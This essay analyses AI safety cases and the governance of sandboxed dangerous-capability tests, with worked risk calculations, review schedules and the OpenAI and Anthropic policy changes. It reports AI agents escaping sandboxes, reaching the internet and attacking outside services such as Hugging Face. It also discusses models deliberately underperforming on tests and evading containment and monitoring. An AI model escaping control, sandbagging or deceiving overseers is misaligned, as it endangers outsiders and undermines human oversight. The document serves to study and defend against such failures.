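| The model cannot break through the barrier | An equally skilled attacker could not | 300 hours of attacks on a disconnected copy | The developer has judged the model's skill correctly |
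| Staff would stop an escape before it did much harm | They react faster than the model can do damage | Timed drills | A real escape would trigger the same alarms as a drill |

The overall claim is that the test is acceptably safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to say how much risk is acceptable.

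A safety case can also be worthless. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's recently written safety case was full of errors and had missed serious fire hazards. Its writers had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork rather than as a way to examine whether the aircraft was safe.

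### How the method came to AI

British nuclear engineers have written safety cases since 1965. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to AI catastrophes and sorted the possible arguments into four categories:

- **Inability.** The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control.** The model could cause one if it were unrestricted, but the safeguards prevent it.
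- **Trustworthiness.** The model could cause one despite the safeguards, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference.** AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the model to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models became more powerful. For computer break-ins, developers could no longer use the inability argument for the strongest models by July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The case for a sandbox is a control argument. It assumes that the model will use its best available strategy for causing harm, so developers don't need to know what the model wants.

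They also proposed six steps for building a whole safety case. The developer describes everything it wants to deploy, lists the unacceptable outcomes, justifies its assumptions about the setting, and divides the system into parts. It then assesses the harm each part could do alone, and finally the harm several parts could do together. The last step might have led OpenAI to ask whether agents in separate sandboxes could exchange messages.

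Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers borrowed the term "safety case" from older industries but left out much of the method. Engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished and justify releasing it as safe on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an airliner is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that a test flight without a crash would not be enough to show it is safe. They also found a published template that went from evidence to the claim that there was no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

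Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case written this way can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had criticised AI safety cases on similar grounds, suggesting that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks from the start. The Nimrod case suggests that starting early and following an established method are not enough, because the people writing the safety case also need to be willing to find problems. Feakins and colleagues offer an illustrative safety argument, but no evidence that their approach would have caught a danger that an AI developer missed.

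Their criticism clearly applies to the isolation norm. A developer that waits until the sandbox is finished to start the safety case can only test whether the sandbox holds. If it had started earlier, it could have asked whether the models needed a connected package service at all.

### Hazards found late, and systems nobody ever certified

The older method is hard to apply to AI even when people follow it properly, because developers discover many of a model's abilities after training, whereas engineers design an aircraft to a specification. For example, the long-task model whose internal use OpenAI paused had failed in ways that none of the existing tests covered, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A developer therefore can't honestly claim to have listed every hazard. Lee and colleagues propose a reusable pattern of argument for such cases,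 in which repeated searches for hazards change what the safety case has to cover. For a sandbox, the developer could claim that it has searched in specified ways, that each hazard it found has a safeguard, and that testing stops if a new hazard appears.

The second pattern compares the new system with what it replaces. An AI system often replaces human work or older software whose safety nobody ever measured, so it has no agreed standard to meet. Lee and colleagues suggest arguing about marginal risk, the risk the new system adds to what was there before. One of their examples is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Its owners may be unable to show that it always picks the right bidder, but they might show that it does no worse than the officials who did the job before.

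A comparison like this is reassuring only to the extent that the old system is safe. If an existing sandbox misses one escape in 20, a new one that is no worse may do the same. The comparison should also account for how often people use each system. A system with half the error rate of its predecessor causes five times as many errors if people use it ten times as often.

### OpenAI's plan for training runs

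Most AI safety cases were meant for decisions about release, but the 2026 incidents happened before release. On September 28, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI called this goal "an aspirational north star" and doubted that such cases could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour.

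According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's plan has a colleague from outside the group that wrote the safety case write a dissent report on its weaknesses, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI plans to pause every affected run.

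The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models by staff or customers. Feakins and colleagues would presumably want one case that covers all of these. OpenAI has since gone some way towards this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, says a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

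On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will not get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers may therefore be unable to check the evidence for some of Apollo's conclusions.

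### When several grounds fail together

Suppose a developer has three grounds for believing that a test won't harm outsiders. Its engineers understand the sandbox, attackers have failed to break out of it, and staff are watching the run. Any one of these would be enough if it were sound, and each has a 10% chance of being unsound. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them fail is

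0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

But all three may depend on the developer's estimate of the model's hacking ability. The engineers ruled out flaws that a model of that ability could find, the developer chose attackers of similar skill, and the security team set the alarms for attacks at that speed. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the estimate is badly wrong, perhaps because the model deliberately did poorly in an earlier test, and that all three grounds fail if it is. If the estimate is right, each ground still has its own 10% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is now

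0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 5.1%.

Sharing one fairly reliable assumption has made a joint failure about 50 times as likely. The table compares some ways to reduce it.

| What the developer does | Chance that every ground fails |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1% |
| Cuts each ground's own chance of failing from 10% to 1% | 5.0% |
| Adds a fourth ground that depends on the same assumption | 5.0% |
| Halves the chance that the assumption is false | 2.6% |
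| Adds a fourth ground that doesn't depend on the assumption | 0.5% |

(The fourth ground also has a 10% chance of failing.) Improving the three grounds separately hardly helps. Checking the estimate, for instance with a second team and different tests, helps much more. Adding a safeguard that would work against a model of any ability, such as removing all network hardware from the test machines, helps even more.

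These figures apply only if each ground is sufficient on its own. If the argument needs all three, the chance that at least one fails is 27%, even when they are independent. Adding reasons to a safety case may therefore strengthen it if any one of them is enough, or weaken it if all of them must hold.

### How to look for shared assumptions

The most direct method is to list the assumptions behind each ground, remove one assumption at a time, and see which grounds still hold. The list should include mundane assumptions, such as that the logs are complete and that the testers attacked the same version of the sandbox. If no ground holds without a particular assumption, the developer should work on that weakness next.

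It also helps to ask where the evidence came from. If one AI model looks for flaws in the sandbox, writes the analysis and reads the monitoring logs, a single defect in that model could undermine all three. People who write a safety case are badly placed to notice this kind of shared dependence, which is a good reason for OpenAI's dissent report.

In its work at OpenAI, for example, Apollo will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If that reasoning is hard to detect, a clean result from the tests or from internal use is less convincing, since subversion might have gone unnoticed. Assessing detectability separately is sensible because it would otherwise be an unstated assumption behind both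 of those results.

OpenAI's defences after July raise the same issue. The company says the Hugging Face attack showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. It now adds monitoring and other layers, cuts its training clusters off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. Those exercises are good evidence about containment if the models try as hard as they can. A model that held back would make the sandbox look stronger than it is, and if it had also held back in capability tests, OpenAI would probably choose weaker monitoring.

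Past failures are another source of information. In Anthropic's incidents, a mistaken belief that the exercises had no internet connection weakened several protections at once. The runs were treated as contained because of this belief, which probably also made watching them live seem less urgent. The models' instructions repeated the mistake, so a model trying to stay within them could still conclude that the systems it attacked were simulated.

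### Acting before anyone knows whether a measure works

A developer can reasonably follow a norm before showing that it works if the norm is cheap and reversible and guards against a large loss. Suppose that a round of dangerous tests on connected machines has a 1% chance of causing £1 billion of damage. Isolation costs £200,000. If it works, it removes 90% of the risk, but the developer is only 10% confident that it works. The expected saving is

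0.1 × 0.9 × 0.01 × £1 billion = £900,000,

which is more than four times the cost. Isolation would be worth paying for at any confidence above about 2%.

But if staff trust the sandbox and run three times as many tests, the developer must be about 75% confident that it works for the norm to reduce the total cost, ignoring anything useful the extra tests reveal. A developer that adopts an unproven measure should therefore limit the number of dangerous tests until it has better evidence.

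The measures frontier developers now use are more burdensome than those in this example. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. Tighter isolation also caused significant costs and delays, and in August a significant number of research tasks were still waiting for secure environments. The delays had presumably affected safety research too, since OpenAI moved it to the front of the queue.

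A mistaken rule does less harm if it can be reversed. A company that isolates its tests for six months and learns that it didn't need to has lost some money and time. Skipping isolation could lead to stolen data or a published weapon design, which the company can't take back. However, some rules are easier to adopt than to drop. Once suppliers sell products that comply with a rule and officials make careers of enforcing it, they have reasons to defend it whatever the evidence shows.

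The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the general principle in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). How sure we need to be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to accept it wrongly. We should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. In numbers, if a needless precaution costs *C* and a missing one costs *L*, taking the precaution is the better choice when the probability that we need it is above

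*C* / (*C* + *L*).

If omitting a needed precaution would be 99 times as bad as imposing an unneeded one, the precaution is justified once the probability of harm exceeds 1%. A regulator who waits until harm is more likely than not implicitly treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

### Who has to supply the evidence

People who agree on the downsides can still disagree about what should happen while the evidence is poor. Some think the government should have evidence of harm before it restricts developers, while others think developers should have evidence of safety before they impose a risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

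The case for the first view starts from the harm that needless rules can do, which can include deaths. For example, in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children Traveling on Commercial Airplanes* (2003), Newman, Johnston and Grossman estimated that a proposed requirement for young children to have their own safety seats on American flights would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in air crashes. But parents would have to buy an extra ticket, and if more than about 5–10% of the families drove instead, the additional road deaths would outnumber the lives saved. An isolation rule could have a similar effect if it made tests so expensive that developers released models without testing them.

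Small costs also add up. Suppose experts suspect 50 hazards, but only one is real. If each precaution costs 1 unit and the real hazard would cost 30, guarding against all 50 would cost 50 units to save 30. People who defend a rule usually describe the hazard it prevents, but hardly anyone counts the rules against hazards that never existed.

The way risks are divided between AI developers and outsiders supports the second view. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests and gained nothing from them, whereas OpenAI chose the models, ran the sandboxes and held the logs. A company in that position can investigate a danger much more easily than its possible victims can. Drug companies already work under such a rule, since they must provide evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

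In its strongest form, though, the second view forbids every option. Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a principle of avoiding any unproven risk gives no guidance, because both regulation and inaction carry risks. British safety law has a more workable standard. As Feakins and colleagues explain, whoever is responsible for a risk must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop when the effort or expense of reducing it further would grossly outweigh the benefit. This standard puts the burden on whoever imposes the risk, but does not require them to prove that the risk is zero.

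Feakins and colleagues suggest that this standard also helps with existential catastrophe, where the harm seems infinite and even a negligible chance of it would seem to outweigh everything else. This is doubtful, because if the harm counts as infinite, the burden of a precaution can never be grossly out of proportion to its benefit. The standard works only after someone has put a finite value on the harm, and people who disagree about AI risk will disagree about that value too.

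### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Several prominent AI researchers called for "evidence-based" AI policy in 2024. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell answered such calls in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence, but argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to study. They also point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They think regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and they list 15 ways to do so.

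Bommasani and colleagues set out the evidence-based position in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science* later that year. Their recommendations include encouraging tests before release, protecting independent researchers who examine AI systems, and monitoring harm after release. Casper and colleagues want many of the same things. Both groups would support a rule that makes developers report escapes from sandboxes, because it imposes little burden and provides information needed for every other decision. They still disagree about how much governments should restrict developers before the reports come in.

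Those who think ordinary scientific caution is too slow for AI have a good argument about timing. If a careful study takes a year and a new model takes the lead every seven weeks, about seven leading models will have been replaced by the time the study is finished. Waiting for a better study, the usual response to weak evidence, is then in effect a decision to go without the rule. But rapid change also makes hasty rules less reliable, because a rule written for one model may be pointless or harmful two models later.

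Aviation is a partial precedent for acting early. The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* points out that aircraft flew internationally under national laws, bilateral agreements and earlier conventions before a common system existed. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, likewise said in September 2026 that her country must start building AI safeguards now, although more research is needed. Early aviation accidents killed dozens of people at most, so the industry could learn from them as they happened. The argument for early rules is stronger where the first accident might be much larger.

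If-then commitments promise safeguards once a model reaches a certain ability. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that people can support such a promise without agreeing on whether the danger is close, as long as they agree on what it would require. A sceptic who expects no model to reach that ability should expect the promise to involve almost no sacrifice. The disagreement returns when a test gives an unclear result, so the commitment should also specify what the developer does then. OpenAI took on the burden of proof in August, when it had only preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs.

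### Whether postponing a failure makes it worse

In their 2025 philosophy paper *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that some safety measures could be dangerous because they succeed for a while. They imagine watching a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she would probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

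Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A serious failure will happen. (They define one as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
- Safety measures raise the level of power that we expect AI to have at its first failure.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

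It follows that we shouldn't take the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle and invite readers to decide which premise to give up. They don't oppose safety measures in general. Sterilising a surgical instrument, for example, doesn't allow it to become more dangerous later.

A simple calculation shows when the argument works. Suppose a failure would cause one unit of harm with today's models and 10% more with each new generation. A safety measure cuts the chance of failure from *h* = 20% to *h* = 10% per generation. Counting only the first failure, the expected harm over *N* generations is

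Σ *h* × (1 − *h*)^*k* × 1.1^*k*, summed from *k* = 0 to *N* − 1.

| Generations until the danger ends | Expected harm without the measure | Expected harm with the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 1.82 |
| The danger never ends | 1.67 | 10 |

If the danger never ends, failure is certain and the measure makes the expected harm six times as large. Cappelen and colleagues are right that this can happen. But the measure is worth having if something better replaces it within 15 generations, because there is then a good chance of avoiding failure altogether.

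Cappelen and colleagues call the hope of avoiding failure "Optimism", and doubt that safety can improve fast enough. Their reasons are that safeguards depend on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety requires much finer control than causing damage does, and that even a brief period in which danger outpaces safety could be disastrous. These are reasons to expect some risk in every generation, but that isn't enough to make eventual failure certain. Failure is certain eventually if its chance stays at 1% per generation, but if the chance starts at 10% and halves each generation, the chance of never failing is about 81%. Fallible safeguards make the second pattern hard to achieve, but Cappelen and colleagues don't show that it is impossible.

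In reply to a different objection, they say that nobody can be completely sure of an AI Armageddon, since a superintelligent system might ignore us. This doesn't contradict their position, because their definition of failure requires far fewer deaths. But it is hard to see why we should be sure of the smaller event if we can't be sure of the larger one.

The table also counts only the first failure. If development continues afterwards and every generation has its own chance of failing, a measure that halves that chance halves the total expected harm, however long the danger lasts. The first failure would still tend to happen when AI is more powerful, but the world would be better off overall, so the second premise would be false. Cappelen and colleagues reply to a similar objection that if they are right about one climb, they are right about every climb. With the numbers above, this reply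 would work if each failure sent AI back to its starting point, as a climber goes back to the ground, but AI developers normally keep their models' abilities after an accident.

Another reply, which they call "Mitigation", is to limit the damage from a failure. They accept ordinary mitigation measures but warn that these may also change when failures happen. If the harm from a failure grows by 10% per generation, an even chance of failing after five or fifteen generations is about 12% more harmful on average than failing after ten, although the average delay is the same. A measure that halves the damage would easily outweigh that increase.

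Whether the third premise holds depends on the kind of safety measure. Chalk lets the climber continue, but a rule that stops her at four feet limits how far she can fall. Pausing training, or requiring a developer to pass a test before it builds the next model, similarly limits the possible harm from AI. Cappelen and colleagues also describe handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber go up and let her slow a fall, and they concede that these could be a great idea.

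A sandbox could increase the danger by persuading a developer or its investors that it was safe to build stronger models sooner, or by hiding a problem until those models arrived. The break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause and strengthen its safeguards, but a similar break-in by a later model might have done far more harm. A developer can look for such problems without letting models attack outsiders. It can stage break-outs on disconnected machines, investigate every failed attempt to escape, and hold back the next model until it has dealt with what it finds.

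## Reviewing a norm as conditions change

A safety norm can stay in use after its justification stops holding. Something similar happened when Ariane 5 reused navigation code that had been left unprotected for reasons that held for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. Those who adopt a norm can make this less likely by writing down, when they adopt it, what would show that its justification no longer holds.

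### A norm whose justification can lapse visibly

The people who write a norm should record the conditions it relies on and, for each condition, an observable sign that it may have failed and who watches for that sign. They should also record the date of the next review and what applies while the norm is in doubt.

Staff should be able to recognise a sign that a norm needs review without first agreeing on whether the norm still works. "The model found a previously unknown flaw in a disconnected copy of the sandbox" is a much better sign than "The model has become too capable", because people with a deadline will argue about the second.

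The authors also have to decide what lapses. If the whole isolation norm expired on its review date, a developer that missed the date would be free to run dangerous tests on connected machines. It is safer if only the permission to use a particular sandbox expires. The norm could then read:

> Staff test a model's dangerous capabilities only in an isolated environment that the head of security has approved for that model. The approval ends after one month, or as soon as one of the listed signs appears. The listed restrictions then apply until the head of security renews the approval.

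The table applies this to the five conditions that the sandbox needs.

| Condition | Sign that it may have failed | Who watches | What applies until the doubt is resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route to the outside is open without the staff's knowledge | An hourly test message from inside reaches an outside address | Network engineer | Staff stop every run |
| The model cannot find new flaws in the sandbox or in any service it can reach | This model or a weaker one finds a flaw in a disconnected copy | Security engineer | Tests run only on machines with no outside connection at all |
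| The model does not look for a way out | Attempts to reach blocked addresses are more frequent than with the previous model | Head of evaluations | Staff run one copy at a time and watch it live |
| Separate runs cannot help one another | A marked file from one run turns up in another | Evaluation engineer | Staff run one copy at a time and wipe all shared services in between |
| Staff notice an attempt in time to stop it | Staff miss a staged escape or need more than 30 minutes to stop it | Someone outside the monitoring team | Staff run only tests that need no dangerous tools |

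The third condition has already failed for several models, so a cautious developer would design the sandbox to work without it. Counting the attempts is still useful, because more attempts put more strain on the other conditions.

Each watcher needs the authority to stop the runs and a deputy to cover holidays. Watchers also have to report what they see, which did not happen at OpenAI before the July attack.

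The restrictions should allow some work to continue, because staff will hesitate to report a sign they are unsure about if doing so stops everything for an unknown time. Someone other than the manager whose project is waiting should decide when to end the restrictions.

OpenAI now has a rule of this kind for part of its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that when its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing in unclear cases is the right default when a break-in could do far more harm than half an hour's delay.

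A longer pause followed on September 20, when a model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, to get limited internet access. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so it works even if an experiment's designers forgot to include a way to stop it.

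### Choosing a review interval

Suppose a condition the norm depends on has a 5% chance of lapsing each month. If no one checks it for *k* months, the chance that it has lapsed is 1 − 0.95^*k*, by the same reasoning as in Rogers's model of copying. This is about 14% after three months and 46% after twelve.

| Monthly chance of a lapse | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
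|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 47% | 72% |

These figures are for a single condition. If the sandbox needs five conditions, each with an independent 5% chance of lapsing per month, the chance that at least one has lapsed after three months is 54%.

How much of this a developer can tolerate depends on the harm that a lapse could do. Let a review cost *R*, let *u* be the monthly chance of a lapse, and let *H* be the expected harm for each month that a lapse goes unnoticed. If the developer reviews the norm every *T* months, a lapse lasts about *T*/2 months on average before a review finds it. The total monthly cost is then roughly

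*R*/*T* + *uHT*/2,

which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*R* / (*uH*)).

In the earlier example, a working sandbox prevented £9 million of expected damage in each round of tests. With one round a month, a review cost of £100,000 and a 5% monthly chance of a lapse, the best interval between reviews is about 20 days, and the chance of an unnoticed lapse never rises much above 3%. If the harm is a hundred times smaller, the best interval is ten times longer, nearly seven months, and a 29% chance of an unnoticed lapse is tolerable. If the harm is a hundred times larger, the best interval is two days. Nobody can do a thorough review that often, so the developer needs automatic checks, or a check before each test.

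The 5% monthly lapse rate is a guess at first. By the rule of three, a developer needs 60 monthly checks with no lapses to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. Checking five conditions every month for a year would provide 60 such checks if all of them pass, assuming the conditions are about equally likely to lapse. It makes sense to start with short review intervals, lengthen them only after such a record, and shorten them again when the systems change faster.

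The calculation also assumes that lapses are spread evenly over time, which is unrealistic for a sandbox. Most of the danger arrives with a new model. A developer that reviews its sandbox every three months, and begins testing a stronger model the day after a review, may rely on an unsuitable sandbox for the whole three months. Certain events should therefore trigger a review whatever the date:

- A new model is ready for testing, or further training has made an existing one more capable.
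- Someone changes the sandbox, the monitoring or any service the model can reach.
- A different team or an outside contractor starts running the tests.
- A model escapes or nearly escapes, at this developer or another one.

Triggers work only if someone notices the event, so norms also need reviews on fixed dates. The events on this list might not have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's tests, but a routine monthly check could have.

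### Review intervals at OpenAI

On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's main public document on how it meets its legal duties under Californian and European rules. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months and to publish any material changes, with reasons, in a changelog within 30 days. Every six months, it decides whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It also updates a report covered by EU law if it has reason to believe that the grounds for accepting the model's risks no longer hold, for instance after a serious incident or further training.

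If a condition has a 5% chance of lapsing each month, there is a 26% chance that it will have lapsed unnoticed after six months, so the triggers for review matter a great deal. OpenAI promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a model may fail, but its published framework doesn't assign each condition a warning sign or someone to watch for it.

OpenAI doesn't consider a six-monthly update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This avoids writing reports that will soon be out of date, but a developer that released a better model every seven weeks would be within a month of the next release about 60% of the time. People may also keep using the old model after the new one is released.

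The framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and it covers internally used models only in some cases. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from an unreleased research model, so the six-monthly schedule would probably not have applied to it. The framework lists sandboxed model execution, with restricted outgoing connections, among OpenAI's security measures. Around the time OpenAI published that, one of its teams was seeing cases of forbidden internet access.

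OpenAI keeps its own rules, which go beyond the law in places, in a separate document called the Preparedness Framework. On August 18, 2026, it announced that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document dated from 2023, although OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had announced a new version 16 months earlier. That version already required safeguards during development for models with "Critical" abilities, which could create unprecedented ways to cause severe harm.

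The rewrite was a response to events rather than a scheduled review. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity. It had learned of the evidence about Astra on August 7 and immediately extended its monitoring from the model's training and tests to every use of the model with tools. A trigger should work this way, with a specific finding leading to a specific new restriction. But the attack was a very harmful trigger, and less harmful warnings had come before it.

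The rewrite took longer, and in late September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its guidelines for training runs. By November 18, the teams of models that OpenAI uses to attack its sandboxes were also trying to contact agents they were not supposed to reach. Because these attacks are continuous, they provide a nearly permanent check of the second and fourth conditions in the table of signs.

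### Review intervals at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy has changed more often. The company published the first version in September 2023 and the second 13 months later. It published a complete rewrite on February 24, 2026, and then four more revisions in under five months, ending with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Thirty days is still a long time for a sandbox, since OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face less than a week after regaining internet access.

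The policy's changelog also contains evidence that reviews can be too frequent. The first version called for comprehensive tests after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months, because the shorter schedule had kept teams running tests when they could have been improving the tests. The review burden *R* in the formula should therefore include the work reviewers would otherwise have done.

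Anthropic makes its changes fairly easy to trace. The introduction to its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the policy changes since the previous report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals the company has met or altered, which outsiders need in order to tell whether it met a goal or lowered it. One goal was to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method of attacking its filters that matched the combined results of its outside testers. Anthropic reported meeting this goal on October 6, 2026.

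### Learning from other developers' failures

Suppose five developers use the same sandbox design, which has an undiscovered flaw, and each has a 5% chance per month of an incident that reveals it. A developer that learns only from its own incidents will take 20 months on average to discover the flaw. If all five share what they find, the average wait for the first incident is about four and a half months. The other four can then repair the flaw before it harms anyone, so the group has one incident instead of as many as five.

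Reports of failures are easier to use than reports of successes. Another company's 10,000 clean runs are of little use unless its models and sandbox were similar in the relevant ways. But if it reports that agents escaped through a package service, other developers can check theirs the same day. Anthropic found its own break-ins by searching its records after OpenAI's disclosure.

A useful report includes the design of the sandbox, the model's abilities, how the failure happened, how long staff took to notice it, and which condition had failed. It also includes the number of runs, because six escapes in 100 runs and six in 100,000 call for different responses. Useful reports also cover near misses, since they are more common than disasters and reveal many of the same weaknesses.

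Companies have reasons not to report incidents. A report may help attackers if the flaw hasn't been fixed, so developers may have to tell one another first and the public later. Reporting can also lead to legal trouble. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A company that looks hard for incidents will record more of them than one that doesn't, and may appear less safe as a result.

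American aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, but this doesn't cover accidents or crimes. AI developers could have similar protection when they report near misses, while remaining responsible for harm to outsiders.

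In September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, including clear ones on reporting incidents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers reports required by law or a voluntary commitment, and other outside contact that OpenAI considers advisable. News of a blocked escape attempt would presumably often stay inside the company, although other developers could learn from it.

### When revision becomes weakening

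If a company can easily revise a rule, it can also easily weaken it, and the pressure to do so is greatest when the rule becomes expensive to follow. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies and found that all of them provided for updates, but only eight included conditions for halting development.

Frequent reviews can increase the risk of wrongly loosening a rule that is still needed. If each review has a 5% chance of this error, the chance of at least one in a year of monthly reviews is 46%. That is the same as the chance of an unnoticed lapse if nobody reviews the rule for a year. A developer can avoid much of this risk by using frequent checks of the conditions only to confirm or tighten the rule, and leaving proposals to loosen it for a rarer and more demanding procedure.

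In the best-known case, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed this unconditional promise. It separated what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and replaced some requirements with public goals that are not hard commitments.

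Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the ability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Longer studies, including a laboratory trial, were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

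These rest on the argument that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The ambiguity is a weak reason for dropping the promise. When results were unclear, Anthropic had already adopted the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and it could have kept doing so. The argument about competition is stronger, and changing a promise is more honest than leaving it in place while expecting to break it. But every developer can use the same argument. If each one continues because it expects the others to, none stops, even if all would prefer a general pause.

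The current policy still contains conditional promises to delay. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, for as long as it believes the lead is significant, and it will match its competitors' safeguards if all of them can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it makes no promise for a close race against a careless competitor, which is probably the most common case. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, thinks leading US developers are often only a few months apart.

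The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the abandoned promise in a list of complaints about Anthropic in October. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety or on principle, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological questions very strictly. In November Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had forced it to. These real sacrifices show that a company may slow down without having promised to. They are weaker evidence of what it would do if a delay meant losing its place among the leaders, which is the situation the old promise was meant for.

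### Making it harder to loosen a rule than to tighten it

The stakes partly explain why dropping a precaution takes more evidence than adopting one. If a 1% chance of harm is enough to justify a precaution, people need to be 99% sure that it is unnecessary before they drop it. An extra requirement makes sense because the company that judges the evidence also gains from dropping the precaution.

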